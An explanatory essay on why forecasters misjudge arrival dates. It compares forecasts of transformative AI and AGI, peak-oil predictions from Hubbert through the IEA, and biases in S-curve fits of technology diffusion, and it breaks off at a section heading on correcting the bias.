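# Why forecasters who rightly expect transformative AI still misjudge its arrival date

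## What it means to be right about AI and wrong about the date

Forecasts of when machines will match people at intellectual work are nearly as old as artificial intelligence (AI). Many forecasters correctly predicted what machines would eventually do but misjudged the date by years or decades.

A chess bet is a small example. In 1968 John McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford, lost a game at a party to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that none would. Levy won the bet by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto in 1978, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts. A program called Deep Thought did beat Levy in 1989, so McCarthy was right about the event but about eleven years too early. Levy was right about the date but underestimated how good chess programs would eventually become.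 In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

"A program will beat Levy" and "a program will beat Levy by 1978" are separate claims and need separate scoring. The first could come true on any day, and no amount of waiting can refute it. The second failed because no program had beaten him by 1978. A forecaster can't excuse a missed date by falling back on the undated claim, and a critic can't treat the miss as proof that the event will never happen. A forecast is *too early* if its date passes before the event happens, as McCarthy's did, and *too late* if the event happens before its date.

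### Transformative AI, AGI and milestones

Levy's bet was easy to settle because everyone agreed on what losing a chess match meant. Forecasts about powerful AI rarely include such a clear criterion.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed test, which a system can pass in several ways. It passes if it can do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It also passes if it can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. A technology built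 around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, passes if it drives the transition itself.

The definition of transformative AI sets a very high bar, which people tend to underestimate. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

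*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, refers to what a system can do, whatever its effect on the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses the term for systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. That definition is serviceable, but others are in use. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, leaves out physical work, and scores OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57%. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

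Either transformative AI or AGI could arrive without the other. A system that only speeds up science could transform the world while failing at much of what people do, which is why Karnofsky wanted the broader term, "transformative AI". An AGI could also remain inside the company that built it for some time without transforming anything. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when society measurably changes. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first use of electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay with electricity may be a poor guide to the delay with AI. Still, a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on labour until 2045" could both be right.

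A dated forecast needs a *milestone*: a stated event, such as "AI does every task better and more cheaply than people", worded so that two people who disagree about AI could agree on whether it has happened. The AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able, among other things, to prove unsolved theorems. AI has since proved unsolved theorems, but people can still disagree about whether it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rightly tries to set a milestone after the fact before arguing that Anthropic's prediction is unlikely to come true.

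However, forecasting platforms must choose events precise enough for a judge to check. Sarma and colleagues note that these narrower targets are easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense, so the platforms' dates are probably earlier.

### Medians, modes and ranges

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Other people then quote one year from the spread, and their choice of year matters a good deal. The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The *modal date* is the date the forecaster thinks most likely.

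Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 5% in each year from 2031 to 2040, with the remaining 5% for later or never. The most likely single year is 2028, but the median is the end of 2031. If 2028 passes without the milestone, the forecaster has little reason to be embarrassed, because the forecast gave that outcome an 80% chance.

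If 2028 passes with no other news, the forecaster still has to rule out that year and scale up the probabilities of the remaining years in proportion. This moves the median two years later, to the end of 2033, after only one uneventful year. A later median is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the original forecast was bad.

A similar confusion arose over *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By publication, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal prediction and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change". Eli Lifland, also on the team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. Several newspapers later compared that modal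 year with the team's newer medians and reported a large retreat. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reasonably objects that these are different measures. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but by less than the headlines implied.

A forecast's range matters as much as any single date in it. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo, who many people think predicted 2027, gave artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin that his median for transformative AI was 2038, but that he could not rule out its arrival within the next nine months. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* defends ranges this wide on the ground that well-informed people keep disagreeing, and that a narrow forecast treats peers who disagree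 as very unlikely to be right.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored, even when they spread the probability over many dates. It is still fair to be suspicious of a very wide distribution, because it fits almost any outcome and a range from next year to the 22nd century gives little help with planning. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Karnofsky's 2016 essay put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Suppose one forecaster says exactly 10%, another says 90%, and transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2036. The first scores 0.01 and the second 0.81. If it does arrive by then, the scores are reversed.

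One event can thus discredit a confident forecaster, but testing someone who said 50% takes many forecasts. The writer Scott Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly* that a median date is as likely to be too early as too late, so over a long list of milestones the misses should be split about evenly between the two.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

A great many dates come out of one short calculation. The forecaster picks something measurable that has been growing, such as computing power, decides what level of it the milestone requires (the *threshold*), and works out when the trend will get there. If the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, then

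years to wait = log(required level / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

The formula multiplies the present level by the growth factor once for each year, so after T years the level has been multiplied by the growth factor raised to the power T. Setting the result equal to the required level and taking logarithms of both sides gives T. The logarithms can have any base, as long as both use the same one.

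Suppose a quantity is 1 today and must reach 1,000 for a milestone, an increase of three orders of magnitude (an *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten). The table shows the wait at a few growth factors if the milestone needs 1,000, and if it turns out to need 10,000.

| Yearly growth factor | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.1 |

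Growth of 1.6 times a year and growth of 2 times a year would both strike most people as very fast, and a few years of noisy data might not distinguish them, but the two rates put the milestone nearly five years apart. On a fast trend, a mistake about the threshold matters less than one might expect. A tenfold error shifts the date by 3.3 years if the quantity doubles annually, but by 24 years if it grows by 10% a year.

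The errors are also lopsided. Dividing the middle growth factor by 1.25 lengthens the wait by 4.7 years, while multiplying it by 1.25 shortens it by only 2.4. A forecaster who is equally unsure in both directions about growth therefore gets a long tail of late dates, which is one reason the modal date tends to fall before the median.

All of this assumes that growth continues at the same rate. Written as a curve, that assumption is the exponential:

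x(t) = x₀ · e^(r·t)

Here x(t) is the level after t years, x₀ is the level at the start, r is the growth rate and e is the constant 2.718…. The yearly growth factor is e^r, so a quantity that doubles every year has an r of about 0.69. An exponential has no upper limit. Most things that grow do have one, and the usual way to put it in is the *logistic curve*, or S-curve, which rises almost exponentially, slows, and levels off:

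x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r·(t − t₀)))

K is the *ceiling*, the level the curve approaches and never passes. The growth rate r now describes only the early part of the curve. The *inflection point* t₀ is the moment of fastest growth, when the level is half of K.

Long before its midpoint t₀, a logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential, so even excellent early data can leave the arrival date very uncertain. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. On a logistic curve with the same start and growth rate r, it reaches 31.1 if the ceiling is 1,100 and 30.9 if the ceiling is 900. Hardly any real measurement could tell these apart, because the ceiling has barely begun to affect growth. Yet the exponential reaches 1,000 after about ten years, the curve with the higher ceiling takes 13.4, and the one with the lower ceiling never gets there.

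### What had come true by December 2026

The expectation that machines would do very hard intellectual work has come true. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"). After the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI was here. Neither specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so their claims can't be checked against a milestone.

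AI's performance on ordinary work is more uneven. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), compares Astra's 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, with its 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office routines. Reliability is also a weakness. According to Huxiu, Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. The effects of AI on output and employment were still small or disputed.

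As of December 2026, AI had not yet met Karnofsky's detailed test. Nobody had shown an AI doing all of a scientist's work, unaided, on a technology with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, or doing most of the world's jobs, a large share of which are physical. People who expected AI to become extremely capable were right. It may well transform the economy too, and its capabilities make that much easier to believe than it was in 2016, but this is still a forecast.

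This limits how anyone can score the dates. A predicted date for transformative AI that has already passed was too early, but a date still in the future can't be scored yet, however plausible or implausible it looks. Alexander faced the same problem in 2023 and used indirect checks: how the same forecasters did on smaller AI advances, whether their answers agreed with one another, and how far their dates moved. Forecasts in other fields can be checked more directly when events have already shown whether the date was right.

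## Peak oil forecasts, 1956 to 2026

Peak oil is the point at which oil production, in one country or worldwide, reaches its all-time maximum. Forecasters have predicted dates for the world peak since the 1950s, and production has kept rising past one date after another. The peak should be easier to date than most events, because companies measure oil by the barrel and nobody seriously doubts that the Earth holds a limited amount.

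### Hubbert's method

The best known of these forecasters was M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell Oil. On 8 March 1956 he told about five hundred oilmen in San Antonio that American production would peak within ten to fifteen years, and world production around the turn of the century. According to Inman's *The Oracle of Oil* (2016), Shell's public relations office telephoned him just before the speech and asked him to tone it down. The caller thought the American forecast was "utterly ridiculous".

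Hubbert first estimated all the oil that people would ever extract, including what they had already burned. His figure for the world was 1,250 billion barrels. He then drew a curve of production per year. It had to start at zero and, since the supply is finite, eventually return to zero. The area under it had to equal his total, because adding up every year's production gives all the oil ever produced. Early production had grown exponentially, so the left side of the curve rose steeply, and Hubbert drew the right side as its mirror image. Half the area under this symmetrical bell curve lies on each side of its top, so production peaks when half the oil has been extracted.

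Hubbert then needed only the height of the curve. He expected world production to peak at 12.5 billion barrels a year, two and a half times the 1956 rate. A bell curve with that height and area would peak in about 2000.

Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand and put them into equations only later (Deming 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*). *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* (Jones and Willms 2018) uses the later version, in which the running total of oil extracted follows the logistic curve from the previous section and the ceiling K is all the recoverable oil. Yearly production is the slope of that curve. It is greatest at the inflection point, where it equals r·K/4, so Hubbert's two world figures imply a growth rate r of 0.04.

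Jones and Willms also give a reason why production might behave this way. The more oil the world has used, the more wells, pipelines and customers it has, which pushes production up. The less oil remains, the harder it is to get out. This is a sensible story, but it has no place for new technology, and Hubbert had a counterexample in his own 1956 paper. Oil production in Illinois had risen, peaked and fallen. Then, from 1937, companies began exploring with seismographs, and Illinois had a second peak about four times as high as the first. Ohio, his other example, had peaked around 1896 and declined slowly ever since. Hubbert drew the future of the United States like Ohio's past. (Ohio itself passed its 1890s record in 2019.)

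### The American peak

Hubbert made two estimates for the United States. With a total of 150 billion barrels, which he thought most likely, production would peak in 1965. He knew that earlier estimates had usually been too low, so he also tried 200 billion, which meant adding the equivalent of eight East Texas oil fields. That extra third delayed the peak by only five years, to 1970.

American production did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and then declined until 2008, when it reached 1.8 billion. Hubbert became famous. In a tribute after his death, the US National Academy of Sciences called his theory a "mathematical proof".

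Hubbert's success deserved less credit than it got. His correct date came from the oil total that he had treated as a generous upper limit. Energy researcher Vaclav Smil adds in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking* (2020) that production in 1970 was nearly 20% above Hubbert's figure, and by 2000 was 2.3 times the level on his curve. The method calculates the date from quantities of oil, so a correct date is weak evidence for it when the quantities are wrong.

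The United States could also import oil, which the world as a whole can't do. When its own production stopped growing, it bought more abroad, and by 1973 its imports had risen from 3.2 to 6.2 million barrels a day. Imports let a country's consumption keep rising while its production falls. If the whole world runs short, prices rise until someone finds more oil or people use less.

Higher prices and new techniques eventually reversed the American decline too. Drillers combined horizontal wells with fracking, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract oil from shale that had been useless to them before. According to Inman, Hubbert was the first person to explain correctly how fracking works. In 2018 the United States produced 4.0 billion barrels, beating the 1970 record, and in 2019 it produced 4.5 billion. Deming calculates that the 2019 figure was more than six times what even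 Hubbert's higher curve gave for that year. By the end of 2021 the country had extracted 239 billion barrels in all, well over the supposed limit of 200 billion. Some of this came from Alaska, which Hubbert's forecast did not cover, but the reversal after 2008 came mostly from shale.

Whether Hubbert was right about America therefore depends on the milestone. He was right that production would start a long decline by about 1970, but a forecast that it would never exceed its level from around 1970 would have looked right for 48 years before turning out to be wrong.

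### The world peak

Hubbert's world forecast cannot be defended in the same way. World production passed 12.5 billion barrels a year in 1966, ten years after he spoke and 34 years before he expected it to reach that level and start falling. Cumulative production passed Hubbert's total of 1,250 billion barrels in 2011. In 2016 the world produced 35.2 billion barrels, and annual production was still growing by about a third of a billion barrels each year. By then, on the figures that Jones and Willms use, the world had extracted 1,423 billion barrels and had another 1,707 billion in proven reserves, which together are two and a half times Hubbert's total.

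Hubbert's two mistakes had opposite effects on the date of the peak. Production grew faster than he expected in the first decade, which would have used up his 1,250 billion barrels sooner and brought the peak forward. But he underestimated the total recoverable oil by so much that the peak didn't come.

### A good fit with the wrong peak

To test whether sixty more years of data would fix the method, Jones and Willms fitted the logistic curve to the running total of world production from 1965 to 2016. The best-fitting curve levels off at a total of 1,922.5 billion barrels. Its growth rate, r, is 0.0617, and a third number, b, is 2.2305, which measures how far below the ceiling the curve starts. The typical error was about 20 billion barrels, or roughly 1% of the total, so the curve and the data look nearly the same on a chart.

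The fitted curve peaks in 2001, but production kept rising for most of the next fifteen years, which were included in the data used for the fit. The fitted total is too low, since it leaves only 500 billion barrels in the ground after 2016, less than a third of what companies already counted as proven reserves.

A curve can fit cumulative oil production closely and still miss the peak, because the cumulative total keeps rising even after yearly production starts to decline. The peak appears only as a slight bend in the total, so a small error in fitting that bend causes a large error in the predicted date.

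The fitted numbers also show how little the date depends on the total. On a logistic curve,

years from start to peak = b / r, where b = ln(K / x₀ − 1)

Here K is the total and x₀ is the oil already extracted by 1965, the starting year. Dividing 2.2305 by 0.0617 gives 36 years, which puts the peak in 2001. The same numbers give an x₀ of about 187 billion barrels.

If the world had twice as much oil, 3,845 billion barrels, and r and the starting quantity stayed the same, K/x₀ − 1 would rise from 9.3 to 19.6, but its logarithm b would rise only from 2.23 to 2.98. Dividing b by 0.0617 gives 48 years, which moves the peak from 2001 to 2013. Doubling the oil delays the peak by 12 years because the amount extracted doubles about every 11 years in the early part of the curve, so twice the oil allows roughly one more doubling.

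If the growth rate had stayed fixed, even a terrible estimate of the total would have shifted the date by only a decade or so, but the real rate changed. With twice the oil and the old growth rate, yearly production would have reached r·K/4, or 59 billion barrels, in 2013. Actual production in 2016 was 35 billion. The world had more oil than the fitted curve allowed and used it more slowly than the doubled curve required. Both delayed the peak, so a forecaster who knew the exact size of the resource could still have been wrong about the date by decades.

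Jones and Willms also tried a model in which reserves grow as technology improves. It fits the record of reserves and production reasonably well and gives a total of about 5,500 billion barrels and a peak around 2052, estimates they rightly call rough. Much the same production history is therefore compatible with a peak in 2001 or around 2052. In 2010 the energy researcher Adam Brandt reviewed 45 mathematical models of oil depletion and concluded that none of them justified naming a year for the peak. The next section explains why early data reveal so little about a ceiling.

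### The dates after Hubbert

People still predicted when oil production would peak. President Jimmy Carter told Americans in April 1977 that world production could probably rise for another six or eight years. The most influential later forecast was *The End of Cheap Oil*, a 1998 *Scientific American* article by two retired geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère. They expected a peak within ten years and wrote that finding the date was "relatively straightforward once one has a good estimate" of the oil left to produce.

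Kenneth Deffeyes, another geologist, predicted that world oil production would peak on Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005. According to Smil's figures, production was nearly 14% higher in 2018 than in 2005.

| Forecast | Total oil assumed (billion barrels) | World peak |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | 1,250 | about 2000 |
| Carter, 1977 | – | 1983 to 1985 |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | 1,800 (Campbell's figure in 1997) | by 2008 |
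| Deffeyes | – | 24 November 2005 |
| Mohr and Evans, 2007 | 2,200 | 2013 |
| Gallagher, 2010 | 2,240 | 2009 |

The last two forecasts in the table appear in Jones and Willms. Steve Mohr and Geoffrey Evans allowed for a somewhat later peak if the total was 3,000 billion barrels. Extracted oil and proven reserves together had passed that figure by 2016, with no sign of a peak. Brian Gallagher's forecast is the oddest of the set, since he was dating a peak he believed had just happened.

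Over the years, the forecasters raised their estimates of total oil and postponed their predicted peaks. Campbell's estimate rose from 1,575 to 1,900 billion barrels, according to *What Ever Happened To Peak Oil?* (Lynch, 2018). On the refitted curve above, an increase of that size delays the peak by three to four years. This helps explain why the predicted peak stayed near for so long. Each new discovery seemed to delay it only slightly, so a forecaster could admit to having underestimated the oil and still expect the peak soon.

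The oil price also helped the pessimists' case. In 1998, when oil was only about $12 a barrel, few people paid attention to Campbell and Laherrère. The price climbed steeply from 2003, and many took this as confirmation of their forecast. Lynch instead blames lost production in Venezuela and Iraq. This plausibly explains the start of the rise, though Lynch also underestimated it, having predicted in 2001 that prices would increase to a new average of $26. He also quotes Ed Crooks of the *Financial Times*, who said that the pessimists, though perhaps fundamentally wrong, were more useful for predicting the market between 1999 and 2013 than many people who were fundamentally right.

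### Was only the date wrong?

Lynch, an energy economist, thinks the theory was wrong from the start. In 1997 he and the economist M. A. Adelman argued in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that growing knowledge always works against depletion in the oil industry. Companies use up oil as they drill, but they also learn where to look and how to extract more. Lynch and Adelman wrote that the pessimists treated the amount of recoverable oil as fixed, when it grows with knowledge. They predicted that forecasters would keep revising the peak to a higher level and a later year, which is what happened.

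Their argument depends on how reserves are defined. Proven reserves are the oil in known fields that companies are at least 90% sure they can extract profitably with existing technology. The figure can therefore rise when prices go up or drilling improves, even if no one finds a new field. For example, before production began in 1997 at Hibernia, a field off Newfoundland, its developers told the Canadian government that it held 563 million recoverable barrels and would last about 20 years. In December 2016 it produced its billionth barrel. The operators then expected 1.6 billion in all, which left about 600 million to extract, more than the original estimate for the whole field.

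Much the same happened worldwide. The world's oil reserves in 2016 would have lasted 48 years at that year's rate of production. That figure had risen by about half a year annually since 1980, even though production was growing too.

Hubbert thought better extraction would slow the decline after the peak but not change the date of the peak. Others at the time disagreed. In 1957 the oil economist Richard Gonzalez argued that better techniques and further discoveries made estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels for the United States conservative, and he cited a government estimate of 300 billion. Hubbert regarded him as one of the industry's worst propagandists. Deming attributes Hubbert's stubbornness to his politics. In the 1930s Hubbert had helped to found technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers rather than markets to run the economy. His politics may well have made him slow to take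 prices seriously, but they can't be the main explanation, because many later forecasters with no interest in technocracy made the same error.

Hubbert's defenders reply that a finite resource must peak eventually, and that shale only postponed the peak. The writer Richard Heinberg holds that *conventional* oil, the kind that flows from an ordinary well, did peak in 2005. Inman gives this some support, reporting that conventional production had been stuck at around 70 million barrels a day since 2006, despite record prices, and that growth had come from sources such as shale, tar sands and biofuels.

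Campbell and Laherrère discussed unconventional oil in 1998 and predicted that the industry would struggle to expand its production quickly enough. Its rapid growth was one of the things they got wrong. Defending the forecast by counting only conventional oil would change the milestone after the date had passed. It also wouldn't help anyone who had prepared for a shortage, since cars run equally well on petrol from shale.

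Adelman and Lynch went too far in the other direction when they called resource limits "a phantom". Even Deming, who is scathing about Hubbert, calls it indisputable that the amount of oil in the ground is fixed, and estimates of how much oil a field holds cannot keep rising forever. But the claim that production must peak someday, like McCarthy's claim about chess, does not help predict the year. The dated forecasts also assumed that the world was already running short of oil. The critics were right to reject that assumption as well as the dates, since for sixty years known reserves grew faster than people could use them.

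### From peak supply to peak demand

Production can also peak because people stop wanting the product. Pennsylvania's output of anthracite, a hard coal, followed an almost perfect Hubbert curve. It fell because customers switched to other fuels, and there is still anthracite in the ground. By the late 2010s, analysts had largely shifted from asking when the world would run short of oil to asking when electric cars and other substitutes would reduce demand.

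The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the standard source for peak-demand dates, the annual *World Energy Outlook*. The IEA insists that none of the report's several scenarios is a forecast, so strictly speaking they cannot be scored as too early or too late, though newspapers report them as predictions. The most widely quoted is the stated policies scenario, which includes measures that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force.

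The IEA's forecast peak dates have moved a good deal in a few years, as *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (Evans and Nam, 2025) shows. In the 2021 outlook, total fossil-fuel use levelled off from the late 2020s and had barely declined by 2050. The 2022 edition, published after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, had oil demand peaking in the mid-2030s. The oil peak moved to before 2030 in the 2024 edition and to around 2030 in the 2025 edition. The gas peak moved further between those two editions, from before 2030 to 2035.

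The 2025 outlook also brought back the older current-policies scenario, which counts only measures already in law. In it, oil demand does not peak before 2050, rising from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, expected 123 million. In all of the IEA's scenarios from a year earlier, demand had peaked before 2030. The change followed heavy pressure from the United States, which provides 14% of the agency's budget and whose officials had complained about early peaks. The IEA's stated-policies figure for oil demand in 2030 had hardly changed, but a reader who took the scenarios for forecasts would think that the agency had become far less sure of the peak's date.

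The date of peak demand is sensitive to small changes in assumptions because the demand curve is nearly flat. Even with current policies, demand grows by less than half a percent a year up to 2035. Slightly lower growth each year would turn this slow rise into a slow fall, and a slightly different assumption about electric cars can move the peak by years while barely changing oil use.

In 2026 a war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. By August the IEA expected world oil demand to fall by 1.6 million barrels a day over the year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast*. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* that the shock had little effect on the agency's main scenarios. But the agency's 2026 outlook added a separate case in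 which governments respond to the crisis by moving away from imported fuel. Oil demand declines more steeply in that case, and the extra reduction could exceed 4% by 2035, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. In November, Blum's *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* (2026) still reported a projected peak by 2030.

If demand doesn't recover from the war, the peak may already have happened. It will take years to find out, because production can pass an old peak decades later, as American production did with its 1970 record.

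## S-curves fitted to the spread of new technologies

The logistic curve that oil forecasters fitted to production is also the usual model of how a new technology spreads, a process researchers call *diffusion*. A few enthusiasts buy the first colour televisions or electric cars, other people copy them, sales accelerate, and growth slows once most of the people who want one have one. A forecaster with a few years of sales figures can fit an S-curve to them in seconds. The curve gives a ceiling (how big the market will get) and an inflection point (when growth will start to slow).

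S-curves fitted to a technology's spread often match past data very well but forecast much less accurately. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) reports that the predicted inflection point tends to fall close to the date of the forecast, and that the predicted ceiling is typically highly uncertain.

### Two curves with the same beginning

Suppose two technologies each start at 1 (a thousand users, say) and grow at r = 0.3, or about 35% a year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000.

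| | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at year 5 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 3% |
| Level at year 10 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 17% |
| Level at year 15 | 47.6 | 82.7 | 74% |
| Inflection point | year 15.3 | year 23.0 | 7.7 years |

After five years the two technologies are only 3% apart, although one will end up ten times as big as the other and its growth will peak nearly eight years later.

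A real forecaster is worse off, because the growth rate is also unknown. If the technology with the lower ceiling grows at 0.3064 instead of 0.3, it also reaches 4.47 in year five, and the two curves stay within 0.6% of each other until then. Few sales figures are accurate to half a percent, so a 2% change in the growth rate is enough to hide a tenfold difference in the ceiling.

When the ceiling is far above the starting level, raising it tenfold delays the inflection point by about ln(10)/r years, which is 7.7 years at r = 0.3 and 3.8 years at r = 0.6.

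### The slowing term

The logistic curve comes from an equation for the speed of growth:

dy/dt = r · H(y) · y, where H(y) = 1 − y/K

Here y is the present level and H is the slowing term, which is close to 1 while the technology is rare and falls to 0 as y approaches the ceiling K. At year five in the example, H is 0.957 for the lower ceiling and 0.996 for the higher one. The forecaster can learn about the ceiling only from that small difference in growth, which ordinary noise easily obscures.

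With perfect data, a forecaster could still find the ceiling, since three exact points determine a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues' more important objection is that H may not be a straight line. Suppose H stays at exactly 1 until the technology is halfway to its ceiling and only then starts to fall. Growth is then purely exponential up to the halfway point, and even perfect data from before that point cannot distinguish a ceiling of 100 from a ceiling of 1,000. If a forecaster fits a logistic curve anyway, the ceiling it gives will come from the assumption that H is a straight line.

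The first buyers of a new product are often enthusiasts, while most people wait until it is cheap and reliable. If the two groups behave differently, early sales contain no information about the second group, which determines the curve's inflection point and most of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated epidemic in which 10% of the population differs from the other 90% in immunity and incubation period. Two quite different choices of these parameters produce case counts that match for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

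Forecasters have made this mistake with real epidemics. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would peak in late October and infect 14.12 million people worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases.

Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* shows how estimates of a curve's ceiling depend on how much of the curve a forecaster has seen. Cook generated 16 noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and used standard software to try to recover the curve. When the points stopped at or before the inflection point, the software failed to find an answer. When they ran up to 88% of the ceiling, repeated trials gave estimated ceilings from 0.83 to 1.70. At 95%, the range was 0.90 to 1.18. The test is harsh on early data because the noise is larger than the first few values on the curve.

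In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data under many different conditions. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. But a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this rule can't help anyone predict the inflection point before it happens.

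### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

If the errors went equally often in both directions, forecasters could average many fits and do quite well. They mostly go in one direction, and market researchers noticed this first, while using a relative of the logistic curve called the *Bass model*. Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published it in 1969. It divides the causes of a first purchase in two:

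dS/dt = (p + q · S/N) · (N − S)

S is the number of people who have bought the product so far, and N is the number who eventually will. The innovation coefficient p is the rate at which people buy without prompting from others. The imitation coefficient q measures how much the likelihood that the rest will buy rises as the number of owners grows. If p is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic curve. Sales peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years.

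*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) points out that the estimated market is often close to the number of people who have already bought. In its analysis of twelve innovations, each 10% rise in cumulative sales went with a rise of about 5% in the estimated market. Communications of the ACM is therefore too optimistic in presenting p and q as quantities that a company can measure from early sales and use to estimate the eventual market.

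Van den Bulte and Lilien then simulated sales from a Bass model, so the model was correct by construction, and the same drift appeared. In conditions typical of marketing, fits can underestimate N and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. For a hypothetical product with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, sales peak after 9.0 years. With errors of that size in p and q, the forecast peak comes after 7.9 years, more than a year too early.

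When Van den Bulte and Lilien tried more flexible versions of the model on six innovations, the estimates drifted even more. Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, also conclude from the research that simple diffusion models tend to forecast better than complex ones. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions, depending on how lopsided the true curve is.

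The most thorough study of the bias is an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort's *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). It simulated logistic growth with a growth rate of 0.3 and moderate noise, then fitted curves to the early part, repeating this 10,000 times for each length of data. When the technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median fit put the ceiling at only 40% of its true value and the inflection point seven years away instead of ten. The downward bias disappeared only when the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate were about right throughout.

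Wagenvoort also tried the more common method of fitting the curve directly to the raw numbers. The median estimate of the ceiling was more accurate, at 70% of the true value, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the true value to twenty times it.

A forecast that underestimates a technology's ceiling can be too early or too late, depending on the milestone. Suppose the technology stands at 50, its true ceiling is 1,000, and it will reach 500 in ten years, when its growth starts to slow. The median fit gives a ceiling of 400 and an inflection point in seven years. It therefore predicts the slowdown three years too early, and it also predicts that the technology will never reach 500.

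Wagenvoort connects the bias with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The comparison fits well for the long run but is less convincing for the short run, where the simulated forecasts stay close to the truth.

### Correcting the bias

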